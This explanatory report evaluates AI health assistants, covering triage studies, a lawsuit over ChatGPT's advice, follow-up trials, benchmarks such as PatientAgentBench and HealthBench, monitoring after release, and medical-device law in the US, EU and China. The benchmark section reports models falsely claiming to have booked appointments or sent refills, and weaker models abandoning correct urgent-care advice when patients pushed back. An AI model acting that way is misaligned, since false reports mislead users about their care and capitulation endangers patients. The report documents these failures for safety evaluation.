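The natural format therefore scored worst, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But every free-text answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, and the scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to find out or watch for.

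This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in ordinary use. It is less reassuring for the patient, who may have no ketone strips and be too ill to follow conditional instructions. A conditional answer is safe only if the assistant follows up to get the result, and neither study tested that. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. ChatGPT Health made one mistake on the basic version of the four emergency descriptions in the original data.

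Two later studies used newer models and free-text answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. On the 50 that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The researchers deliberately included many questions about dangerous situations, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

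The other study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), tested Afu and five other systems in August on 50 cases in Chinese, three times each. Some cases contained misleading cues, such as relatives making light of the symptoms. In the *Nature Medicine* study, such remarks had shifted ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. Afu and three of the other systems sent all 25 emergencies to the emergency department every time. Only one of Afu's 75 answers on the less urgent cases sent the patient there unnecessarily. The six systems were much worse at distinguishing people who needed an ordinary appointment from those who could stay at home.

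This is a strong result for Afu, but it rests on only 25 emergencies. If they were a random sample, a system that misses 11% of such cases would still get all 25 right about one time in twenty. Urological emergencies also tend to have striking symptoms, which may make them easier to spot. An answer that sends someone to hospital can still be unsafe in other ways. Across all six systems, 3.1% of answers contained an error that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

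### The Winters lawsuit

All these tests use a single message, but a user's illness may develop over months of conversations. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) nearly killed him (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)).

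According to the complaint, Winters spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only if he had eight to ten more episodes. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, also claims that the chatbot used his faith and trust against him. Winters used GPT-4o, as did Wan.

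OpenAI has reportedly responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and is not meant to replace one. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Samuel Nelson's parents had made a similar claim in May. The published accounts of the newer case don't establish whether the clots caused the patient's earlier symptoms, or whether a doctor would have found the clots in time.

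If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT waited for symptoms to recur. During follow-up, each unexplained recurrence of a symptom should make referral more likely. The software can enforce this by counting episodes, for example by sending anyone who has a second unexplained dizzy spell in a month to a clinician, whatever the assistant has concluded so far.

### Does automated follow-up improve health?

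Trials of automated follow-up long predate language models, and collecting information has often achieved nothing by itself. Tele-HF, an American trial published in 2010, randomised 1,653 people who had recently been in hospital with heart failure. Half were asked to phone an automated system every day to report their symptoms and weight, and staff reviewed the answers on weekdays. Within six months, 52.3% of this group had died or gone back to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those who received ordinary care. One in seven of those assigned to the system never used it, and by the last week only 55% were still calling at least three times a week.

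A German trial of about 1,500 heart-failure patients, TIM-HF2, had a better result in 2018. Patients sent daily measurements to a centre where doctors and nurses were on duty day and night and could change treatment. Over a year they lost 4.9% of their days to death or unplanned hospital stays for heart disease, compared with 6.6% in the comparison group. Round-the-clock staffing is the most obvious difference between the two trials, but they also enrolled different patients, so it may not explain the whole difference in results.

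The British HOME BP trial (2021) followed 622 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. Those in the digital group entered their readings on a website that explained them and prompted their doctor to make a medicine change agreed in advance. After a year, their average systolic pressure was 138, compared with 142 under usual care. This difference is worthwhile across millions of people, even though it is small for one person.

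In 2023, Nayak and colleagues at Stanford tested a voice assistant that adjusted insulin in a randomised trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who were starting or changing a once-daily dose. Half reported their morning blood sugar to a smart speaker, which told them how much insulin to take under a protocol set by clinicians. The assistant users reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the comparison group had not reached one after eight weeks. By then, 13 of the 16 assistant users had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 people in the comparison group.

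That trial is now dated because its software used a rule-based dialogue, which is very different from a current chatbot. It was also too small to detect a rare dangerous error. It is still a good idea to divide the work as the trial did, by collecting the number through conversation and using a fixed protocol to set the dose.

More recent studies are larger but show less about how assistants handle danger. Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar below the diabetic range) to a prevention programme run by either an AI app or human coaches. The app chose when to send each person advice about food and exercise. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met the goals for weight, activity or blood sugar. The app could therefore match human coaches at encouraging healthy habits in people with no urgent illness.

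Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Georgia, had AI voice agents phone 2,000 mostly older patients to collect blood-pressure readings, and passed worrying readings or symptoms to clinical staff. The calls had reached 85% of the patients when Emory presented the results in September 2025. There was no comparison group, and collecting a reading is only one step in follow-up. Contacting patients may not improve their outcomes; in a 2024 American trial of 4,736 patients, an automated texting programme after hospital discharge did not significantly reduce return visits within 30 days.

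There is even less evidence on how language models that run the whole follow-up process affect patients' health. Guan and colleagues have begun a randomised trial of Healink, which could provide some if it measures missed emergencies and return visits as well as the quality of answers.

### A framework for long-term follow-up

Most assistants treat each conversation as a separate task. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, argue that the software must keep track of the person's goals and what is still unresolved, because remembering past conversations is not enough. They draw on about 40 earlier studies and divide the work into four parts.

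The care of a patient who has just left hospital after heart failure illustrates coherence, continuity, adaptation and agency. Coherence means connecting the discharge plan, the medicines, the daily weight and the reasons behind each decision. A missed dose and a rising weight may each look minor, but together they suggest that fluid is building up. Continuity means returning to unfinished matters, such as an appointment that never took place. Adaptation means changing the plan when a doctor sets a new target, or when the patient becomes stable and needs fewer check-ins. Agency concerns who decides. The assistant may direct the patient in the first weeks and later help them read the trends and judge when to call the clinic.

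Lin and colleagues propose a check for each part, such as whether the assistant returns to an unresolved concern without the user raising it again. They have not built or tested such a system, so there is no evidence yet that meeting the framework's requirements improves health.

They also point out that two of the requirements can conflict. An assistant that holds firmly to its earlier conclusions may come to treat a guess as settled, while one that revises them too readily loses track of the person's history. Labelling each conclusion as tentative or confirmed helps, as it does for profile entries. The fourth part needs a firm limit. An assistant can reasonably send fewer routine messages as a patient gains confidence, but only a clinician should change the amount of weight gain that triggers a call to the clinic.

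### Consent, frequency and dependence

An assistant should ask for consent to send messages about a patient's profile, even if the patient has already agreed to keep one. People should be able to choose which conditions it asks about, at what hours and by what means. Notifications on a locked screen shouldn't reveal a diagnosis. People should decide separately whether the assistant may contact a relative or a clinic, and in what circumstances. It should ask them while they are well, because someone with a blood sugar of 2.8 mmol/L may be too confused to decide.

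Consent must also be ongoing, as Lin and colleagues recommend. They also want an assistant that acts for someone to be explicit about when, why and on whose authority it does so. Users are entitled to delete old readings or turn off notifications, but the assistant should explain what it can no longer detect. If the clinic relies on those readings, it needs to know that they have stopped.

How often an assistant should make contact depends on the patient's condition. Daily contact makes sense in the first weeks after heart failure or while an insulin dose is changing, but may be pointless for someone whose blood pressure has been steady for a year. People also ignore questions more easily as they receive more of them, and the falling use in Tele-HF suggests that they tire quickly even after a serious illness. A company that measures success by how often people open the app has a reason to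 send too many messages. It could limit routine messages, exempt urgent ones from the limit, and require a clinical reason for each type of message.

Dependence can develop even when every message is correct. A person who hears from an assistant each morning may assume it would notice anything serious, and put off calling a doctor about a symptom it never asked about. The assistant should say clearly what it watches for and what it doesn't. "Your blood pressure is within your target" is safer than "everything looks good", which could reassure someone with chest pain.

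As one test, Lin and colleagues suggest checking whether people rely on the assistant less over time while their health stays the same or improves. That suits someone learning which meals raise their blood sugar, but a person with dementia may need more help each year. For most users, the assistant can explain its reasoning, teach the warning signs, and make sure they have the clinic's number saved outside the app.

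If a fault stops messages to 10 million people for a day, some will assume the silence means they are well, the same mistake a badly designed assistant makes when a user stops replying. The company should tell users by another route that monitoring has stopped, starting with those at highest risk. It should do the same for anyone whose subscription ends or whose meter has disconnected.

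## How can an assistant be tested before release and watched afterwards?

Tests before release can find the mistakes a health assistant makes often, but they can't prove that dangerous mistakes are extremely rare. That would take a huge number of test cases, and users will ask questions nobody thought to include. The company therefore has to keep looking for errors after release.

### What a clean test result proves

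Suppose clinicians check *n* independent answers and find none harmful. If a fraction *p* of all answers is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a test of 3,000 answers finds none that are harmful, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 1,000. At Afu's volume, an assistant with that rate would give 20,000 harmful answers a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers if none are harmful, or about 470,000 if one is. Even a very good assistant can fail the 300,000-answer test by bad luck, since one with a true rate of one in a million still has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful answer.

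At two minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take 10,000 hours, or about five doctors working for a year. A large company can afford that. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June. OpenAI does not say how many came from any one model, and each new version needs its own check. AI judges can check far more answers, but if they miss half of the harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers doubles to 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers checked.

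The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real questions. If 1% of real questions are of a kind missing from the test, and the assistant answers 5% of those harmfully, then at least one answer in 2,000 is harmful, however many tests the assistant has passed. Rewording one case a hundred times adds little evidence, because the versions tend to fail together. The headline figure in the triage study of ChatGPT Health came from four case descriptions.

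Real questions often contain a mistake. Duke University School of Medicine gives the example of a patient who asks what dose of a drug to take for a condition, when the drug or the diagnosis may be wrong. A test question that names the correct drug and diagnosis would not show whether the assistant notices such mistakes. A reviewer who checked only for warnings would also have passed an answer from another conversation, in which a chatbot warned that only professionals should carry out a procedure and then explained how to do it at home.

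### Simulated patients with records and tools

PatientAgentBench, which Amazon researchers published in July 2026, tests an assistant in whole conversations. Each of its 1,200 scenarios has a simulated patient with a medical record, a personality and a reason for getting in touch. Two thirds of the scenarios involve several conditions or medicines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, wrote them all. The assistant can read the record but has to ask the patient what is wrong. It has 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, virtual visits and changes to the record, and each booking or refill affects what the tools return later.

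Vatanparvar and colleagues gave ten models the same instructions and tools and tested each one on every scenario. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the 12,000 conversations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria. An average of 3 or more counts as a pass. The table shows three of the six dimensions.

| Model | Overall score, out of 5 | Triage passes | Clinical safety passes | Workflow accuracy passes |
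|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.25 | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.20 | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.16 | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.78 | 60% | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 36% | 94% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 47% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.45 | 46% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.40 | 32% | 79% | 72% |
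| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.10 | 32% | 56% | 58% |

Even the weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The models lost triage points mostly for acting before they had asked enough questions, such as renewing a prescription for someone on several medicines without asking about new symptoms. They did worse with patients who were terse, stoic or sceptical, and the weakest models sometimes withdrew correct advice to seek urgent care when the patient objected.

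The four strongest models failed on clinical safety or workflow accuracy in 1% to 3% of conversations. In nearly all of their worst safety failures, they left out a crisis hotline when a patient was suicidal. Their workflow errors included telling patients that an appointment was on 2 July when the tool had booked 3 July. The weakest models claimed to have booked appointments or sent refills when they had done neither. Even if a model had no failures in 1,200 conversations, the statistical upper limit on its true failure rate would be 1 in 400.

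Under the criteria on medicines, a conversation gets the lowest safety score if the assistant recommends a harmful combination or tells the patient to stop a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's approval. A conversation can score 4 only if the assistant checks the patient's current medicines, allergies and other conditions before giving guidance. It can score no more than 3 if the assistant says "take acetaminophen instead of ibuprofen" without framing this as education or telling the patient to confirm it with a clinician.

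The rule about stopping medicines, if applied literally, would penalise an assistant for telling someone with a new rash to stop lamotrigine at once. The test needs an exception for such emergencies. Otherwise, a company that trains its assistant to score well could end up with one that is slow to tell people to stop a medicine in an emergency.

The test's criteria for using the patient's record match what a sound profile requires. The assistant may refer only to documented medicines, conditions and results, and must not infer diabetes because metformin is listed. It should treat an empty allergy field as possibly incomplete and confirm entries that may be out of date. But conversations averaged only 6.5 turns and each began with a newly generated record, so the test can't show whether an assistant remembers an allergy after a year, which MedMemoryBench measures.

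Eight clinicians checked the AI judges on 75 conversations. The judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% of conversations for clinical safety and 93% for conversational quality, with the other dimensions in between. Clinicians agreed with each other to a similar degree, 63% to 93%. A one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. On clinical safety, the judges scored almost a full point lower than the clinicians on average, so the models may be somewhat safer than the table suggests. However, the judges gave a 4 by default when a conversation hardly raised a safety issue, and those passes are weak evidence of safety.

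The two models used as judges also top the ranking. They did not see which model wrote each reply, but a model may still score its own style higher. Vatanparvar and colleagues all work for Amazon, which offers a health assistant to the public. They tested research agents, so the scores don't show how well Amazon's product performs. However, Amazon has released the test and could publish its assistant's score.

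Rewriting an agent's instructions to fix weaknesses found by the test raised its overall score by 0.21 points and brought pass rates close to 99%. This suggests companies can fix many of these faults without a better model. The evidence would be stronger if the gains held on scenarios and criteria that weren't used to write the instructions.

### HealthBench and its harder successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply, and another model grades it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. HealthBench Professional uses the same approach for questions clinicians ask in their work, favoring difficult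 ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100. HealthBench Hard is a more difficult part of the original test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score falls from 68.2 to 64.7.

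A model can lose points for leaving out a useful detail or for missing an emergency, and the total score combines both, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that 35% of the answers are unsafe. For medication guidance, a company would need to report separately how often the model failed criteria where a failure could injure someone.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where small differences in score may no longer reflect real differences in quality. It recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, where models still have room to improve. But that test is less like consumer use. A doctor asking about a dose usually knows which facts about the patient matter, while a patient with kidney disease may not mention it.

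OpenAI wrote both tests and reports its own models' results, so independent runs would be valuable. It also set up Astra's health evaluation incorrectly and corrected the scores on 22 September, 19 days after the system card came out.

In a separate comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Another panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found fewer missed warning signs in the model's answers. This is good evidence about the quality of written answers, but it doesn't show what people do after reading them.

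### What happens when people use the chatbot

A chatbot can lose most of its advantage when a person uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

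When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. This was well below their results when tested without users, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

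Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a volunteer whose scenario involved bleeding around the brain. The volunteer reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. Another user sent a very similar message and was correctly told to get emergency care.

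The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old by now, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Newer models are much better at noticing missing facts, as the tests on painkiller doses showed. This should help with the first loss of information, but it may not help users choose among several suggestions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas a real patient knows more about the symptoms but may be frightened or confused.

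Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by one of the Oxford researchers, argues that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But the triage test of ChatGPT Health used written cases, so it can't show whether people now do better with a chatbot than without one. Google's small hospital study of AMIE involved real patients, but a human supervisor watched each conversation.

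The Oxford findings also raise a doubt about the simulated patients in PatientAgentBench. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with simulated users, who did better than the real ones, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Amazon's clinicians rated the benchmark's simulated conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism, but a simulated patient can sound natural without making the mistakes that real people make.

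Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford (2026) that these systems need testing with "diverse, real users", just as new medicines need clinical trials. For medication guidance, the company could recruit older people who take several medicines, let them use the assistant, and record whether they would then take the tablet, how many they would take, and whom they would call. A study of a few hundred people could find common misunderstandings but would be far too small to find rare errors.

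### Releasing a version in stages

Afu answers about 300,000 questions every 22 minutes, so real use produces enough cases to reveal very rare errors, if someone recognises them. Releasing a new version in stages limits the harm in the meantime. If the new version gives a harmful answer to one question in 2,000, it will do so about 10,000 times a day when everyone has it, but about 100 times a day when 1% of users do.

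The company should choose the first users at random. Volunteers tend to be keener and may be younger and healthier, so a version that works well for them may fail people who take eight medicines. Random selection also allows a fair comparison with users who still have the old version. Before the release begins, the company should decide which results would stop the release, because once a launch date is set, the company will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

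OpenAI tried Health in ChatGPT with people from a waiting list before the wide launch, Fierce Healthcare reports. OpenAI says physicians also tested it extensively before the July release, but the launch announcement gives no error rate the product had to meet first.

### Finding harm among millions of conversations

Clinicians should review a random sample of conversations to estimate the overall error rate, and a separate sample of high-risk conversations to find dangerous errors quickly. Suppose 200 of 20 million daily answers are harmful, and a team of about four doctors can review 1,000 answers a day. If they reviewed only a random sample, they would find a harmful answer about once every 100 days.

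Now suppose software picks out the riskiest 1% of answers, such as those about insulin or a dose change, and that these include half of the harmful ones. The clinicians would be looking for 100 harmful answers among 200,000 and would find one every two days. They would still need the random sample to find kinds of danger that the software misses.

Reviewers need to see the user's profile and earlier conversations as well as the assistant's answer. Someone who read only one of ChatGPT's replies to Wan might have seen a small dose reduction and missed that her dose was heading for zero. Reading the extra material makes review slower and more intrusive. The company should remove names, restrict who can read the conversations, and tell users that clinicians may read them.

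User reports can reveal errors that neither sample contains. OpenAI uses conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors to test whether a new model repeats the mistake or makes another. But users can only report mistakes they notice, and someone who becomes seriously ill may never connect the illness with the assistant, so relatives, pharmacists and doctors need a way to report too. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with the assistant, so assistants should make it easy for patients to share their conversations with a clinic.

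OpenAI also runs software that looks for possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health answers. OpenAI found that the share of answers with at least one flagged issue fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the share itself. A fall from 1% to 0.29% would leave 2.9 million flagged answers per billion, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% would leave 29 million. Many of the flagged errors may be harmless, and the software may miss some dangerous ones.

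With users' separate consent, a company or outside researchers could check hospital records for harm by counting admissions for low blood sugar, bleeding or kidney injury in the month after medication guidance. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant would make the groups comparable. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people often ask about medicines when they are already unwell.

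Suppose each group has a million people, and 1,000 in the group with the old version go to hospital for one of these reasons. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 90 between the groups, so the comparison could detect 100 extra admissions (a 10% rise) but not 20.

### When the company changes the model

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August 2026, two weeks after it launched Health to US adults. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous production model on difficult conversations and says it continues to monitor performance after launch. With updates this frequent, a safety test can go out of date within weeks. Changes to the drug database, the memory system or the assistant's instructions can also introduce errors, even if the model stays the same.

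Before each change, the company should run the same cases through the old and new versions and review every answer that got worse. Suppose the old version fails 300 of 10,000 cases and the new one fails 150. If the old version handled 40 of those 150 cases correctly, and most of those 40 involve warfarin, people who take warfarin may be worse off with the new version. The company should fix the warfarin failures before release or keep those people on the old version.

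If a serious fault appears after release, the company needs to be able to restore the previous version within minutes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable, but it kept GPT-4o itself in ChatGPT until February 2026. A company can also switch off a single function, for example by referring every question about methotrexate to a pharmacist until it has fixed the fault. Restoring the old version is not always safe, because it may contain an error that the new one corrected.

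People who received bad advice may still be following it after the company withdraws the version that gave it, so the company has to record which model, instructions and drug data produced each answer. It can then use that record to find everyone who asked about the medicine, tell them what was wrong, and explain what to do now. It should also keep a copy of each withdrawn version so that investigators can check whether the same question would produce the same advice again.

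### What the companies publish about harm

OpenAI publishes more test results than Ant or Amazon, but its reports on live use leave out the most important figures. Its July launch announcement does not give the number of people harmed, serious incidents, or answers that clinicians judged dangerous. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes users who benefited. After one woman consulted ChatGPT, her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital, and recovered 95% of the vision in one eye. Like the lawsuits, these stories show what can happen but not how often it happens.

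Ant has published Afu's user numbers and the share of reviewed answers that doctors agreed with, but neither figure measures harm. It also helped to create MedMemoryBench, but that test left out Afu's own memory system. Amazon's researchers describe the failures of research agents in detail, but not those of the assistant that Amazon offers its customers. None of these publications lets an outsider estimate how many people the products injure or help.

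Science News reports that ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, ranked the use of AI chatbots in medicine as the most significant health technology hazard of 2026. The ranking reflects expert judgment about risk rather than a count of injuries. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reports that Scott Winters's lawsuit asks a court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe. Auditors would need OpenAI's internal error rates and incident records, because public benchmark scores can't establish whether the product is safe.

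In addition to any incident reports the law requires, a company could publish a short table every three months. It would give the number of answers about high-risk medicines, how many of them clinicians reviewed, how reviewers chose them, how many were harmful, and how many injuries the company confirmed. It would also list the versions the company withdrew and how long each fault went unnoticed.

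Companies have a reason to resist, because the one that looks hardest will find the most errors. Suppose one company reviews 1,000 random answers and finds none harmful, while another reviews 100,000 and finds five. The second will get worse headlines, yet it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 9,500 of its answers are harmful. The first can only be that confident that its rate is no higher than 1 in 333.

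## What does the law require, and may an assistant prescribe?

Most of the legal duties of a health assistant's maker depend on whether the assistant is a medical device. The maker of a device may need a regulator's permission before selling it, and must report serious injuries afterwards. The maker of a general information or wellness product must still obey consumer and privacy law, but no regulator checks the product's medication guidance in advance. Countries and US states decide whether software may write a prescription under separate laws on doctors and pharmacists.

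### How the stated purpose decides

In the US, the EU and China, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The US definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A language model sold as a writing aid would therefore become a device if its maker sold it as a way to adjust insulin.

A disclaimer is evidence of the maker's purpose, but regulators can also look at the advertising and the design. OpenAI says Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also invites people to connect their medical records and ask what the results mean. A regulator could weigh that invitation against the disclaimer.

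The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, leaves most low-risk wellness products alone. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app can promote sleep and a balanced diet, and can say that these may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. A product does not qualify as a wellness product if people use its output to make treatment decisions, such as what dose to take. For products that use a sensor to estimate measures such as blood pressure, the FDA also looks at the user interface. If an alert recommends a specific clinical action, the product falls outside the wellness category, even if a disclaimer says otherwise.

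A product in the wellness category may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but only if it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This restriction makes the category a poor fit for chronic disease follow-up. A woman with diabetes and a blood sugar of 2.8 mmol/L needs to hear that this is dangerously low and that she should take sugar now. To stay in the wellness category, a company would have to send her a much vaguer message.

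Some wellness software falls outside the legal definition of a device, and some meets the definition but the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* puts apps that link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease in the second group. These apps have less legal protection than the first group because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a new law. In mid-2025, the FDA insisted that wearables that estimate blood pressure were medical devices. In January 2026, it accepted that some could be wellness products, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

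### Why the exemption for doctors' software leaves patients out

A US law of 2016 exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional check the basis for each recommendation.

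An assistant that advises patients fails the third condition, and the FDA says that software which gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The exemption assumes that a trained person will judge the advice before anyone acts on it. Even professionals tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much, which the FDA calls automation bias, and patients usually have less knowledge to help them spot a bad one.

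As a result, software that warns a doctor about a drug interaction can be exempt, while the same warning shown to a patient is a device function. The FDA says it will apply its existing policies to software for patients, and under those policies it already doesn't pursue some simple tools, such as medication reminders. All of this guidance is non-binding.

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision kept many existing policies and did not fundamentally change the FDA's approach. The revision did not extend the exemption to consumer assistants.

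### Example: a new insulin dose after a morning reading

A man with type 2 diabetes takes 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. One morning his meter shows 11.2 mmol/L, about 200 mg/dL, and he asks his health assistant whether he should take more tonight. The assistant could explain how doctors usually adjust insulin and suggest that he call the clinic, or it could tell him to take 22 units.

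In the US, the second answer is a device function. The FDA lists a closely similar example, software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from blood sugar, food and planned activity. This software does not qualify for the exemption because the user is a patient and because the decision is urgent.

The FDA has allowed a product that does something similar under a doctor's control. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the agency cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025, and the company announced the clearance the following June. The company calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. The language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe.

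UpDoc is available only on prescription. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if a reading is too high or too low. If the man in the example had such a plan, and his doctor had set a rule of adding two units after a high reading, UpDoc could apply that rule and tell him to take 22.

UpDoc got its clearance through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin app called d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The summary doesn't report how often the app records a wrong number during a conversation,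 such as 50 units instead of 15, and even a perfect algorithm would calculate a wrong dose from a wrong number.

The clearance also lets UpDoc add languages, connect new meters and raise the maximum dose that clinicians can set, all without a new application, provided that the new version passes every automated test and keeps the dosing logic fixed. Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* points out that other assistants based on language models don't have to follow the same route.

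The EU has no equivalent exemption for software aimed at professionals. In a case brought by the French trade body Snitem, its Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses is a medical device, even though doctors used it. Under the current Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, rising to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that advises taking 22 units of insulin would therefore be in class IIb or III, and an independent assessor, called a notified body, would have to examine it before its release.

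Such a device will also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its maker will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately. Those uses include emergency patient triage, so an assistant that triages emergency patients might have to comply eight months sooner for that function. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

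In China, the assistant's legal status depends on the source of the man's reading as well as on the advice. Under the device regulator's 2021 guidance, AI software is a medical device if its core function is to analyse data from medical devices for a medical purpose. If it gives clinical advice, including medication guidance, and relies on a new kind of algorithm, it falls into class III, the strictest. Software that works only from non-device data, such as a patient's own account of symptoms, is not a medical device. A reading sent by a connected meter clearly counts as device data, but a company might argue that a number typed into a chat is only the patient's account.

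Even with a device licence, the assistant could not prescribe in China. The 2022 national rules on online care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription, and ban using AI to generate one automatically. Online services must also belong to a licensed physical hospital, as Athni reports. Since 2018, doctors working online have been able to treat returning patients with a common or chronic disease that a doctor has already diagnosed in person. Such a doctor could therefore change this man's dose.

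| Answer to the man's question | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors usually adjust insulin | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "Take 22 units", calculated by the assistant | Device | Device, class IIb or III | Device, probably class III, and a doctor must set the dose |
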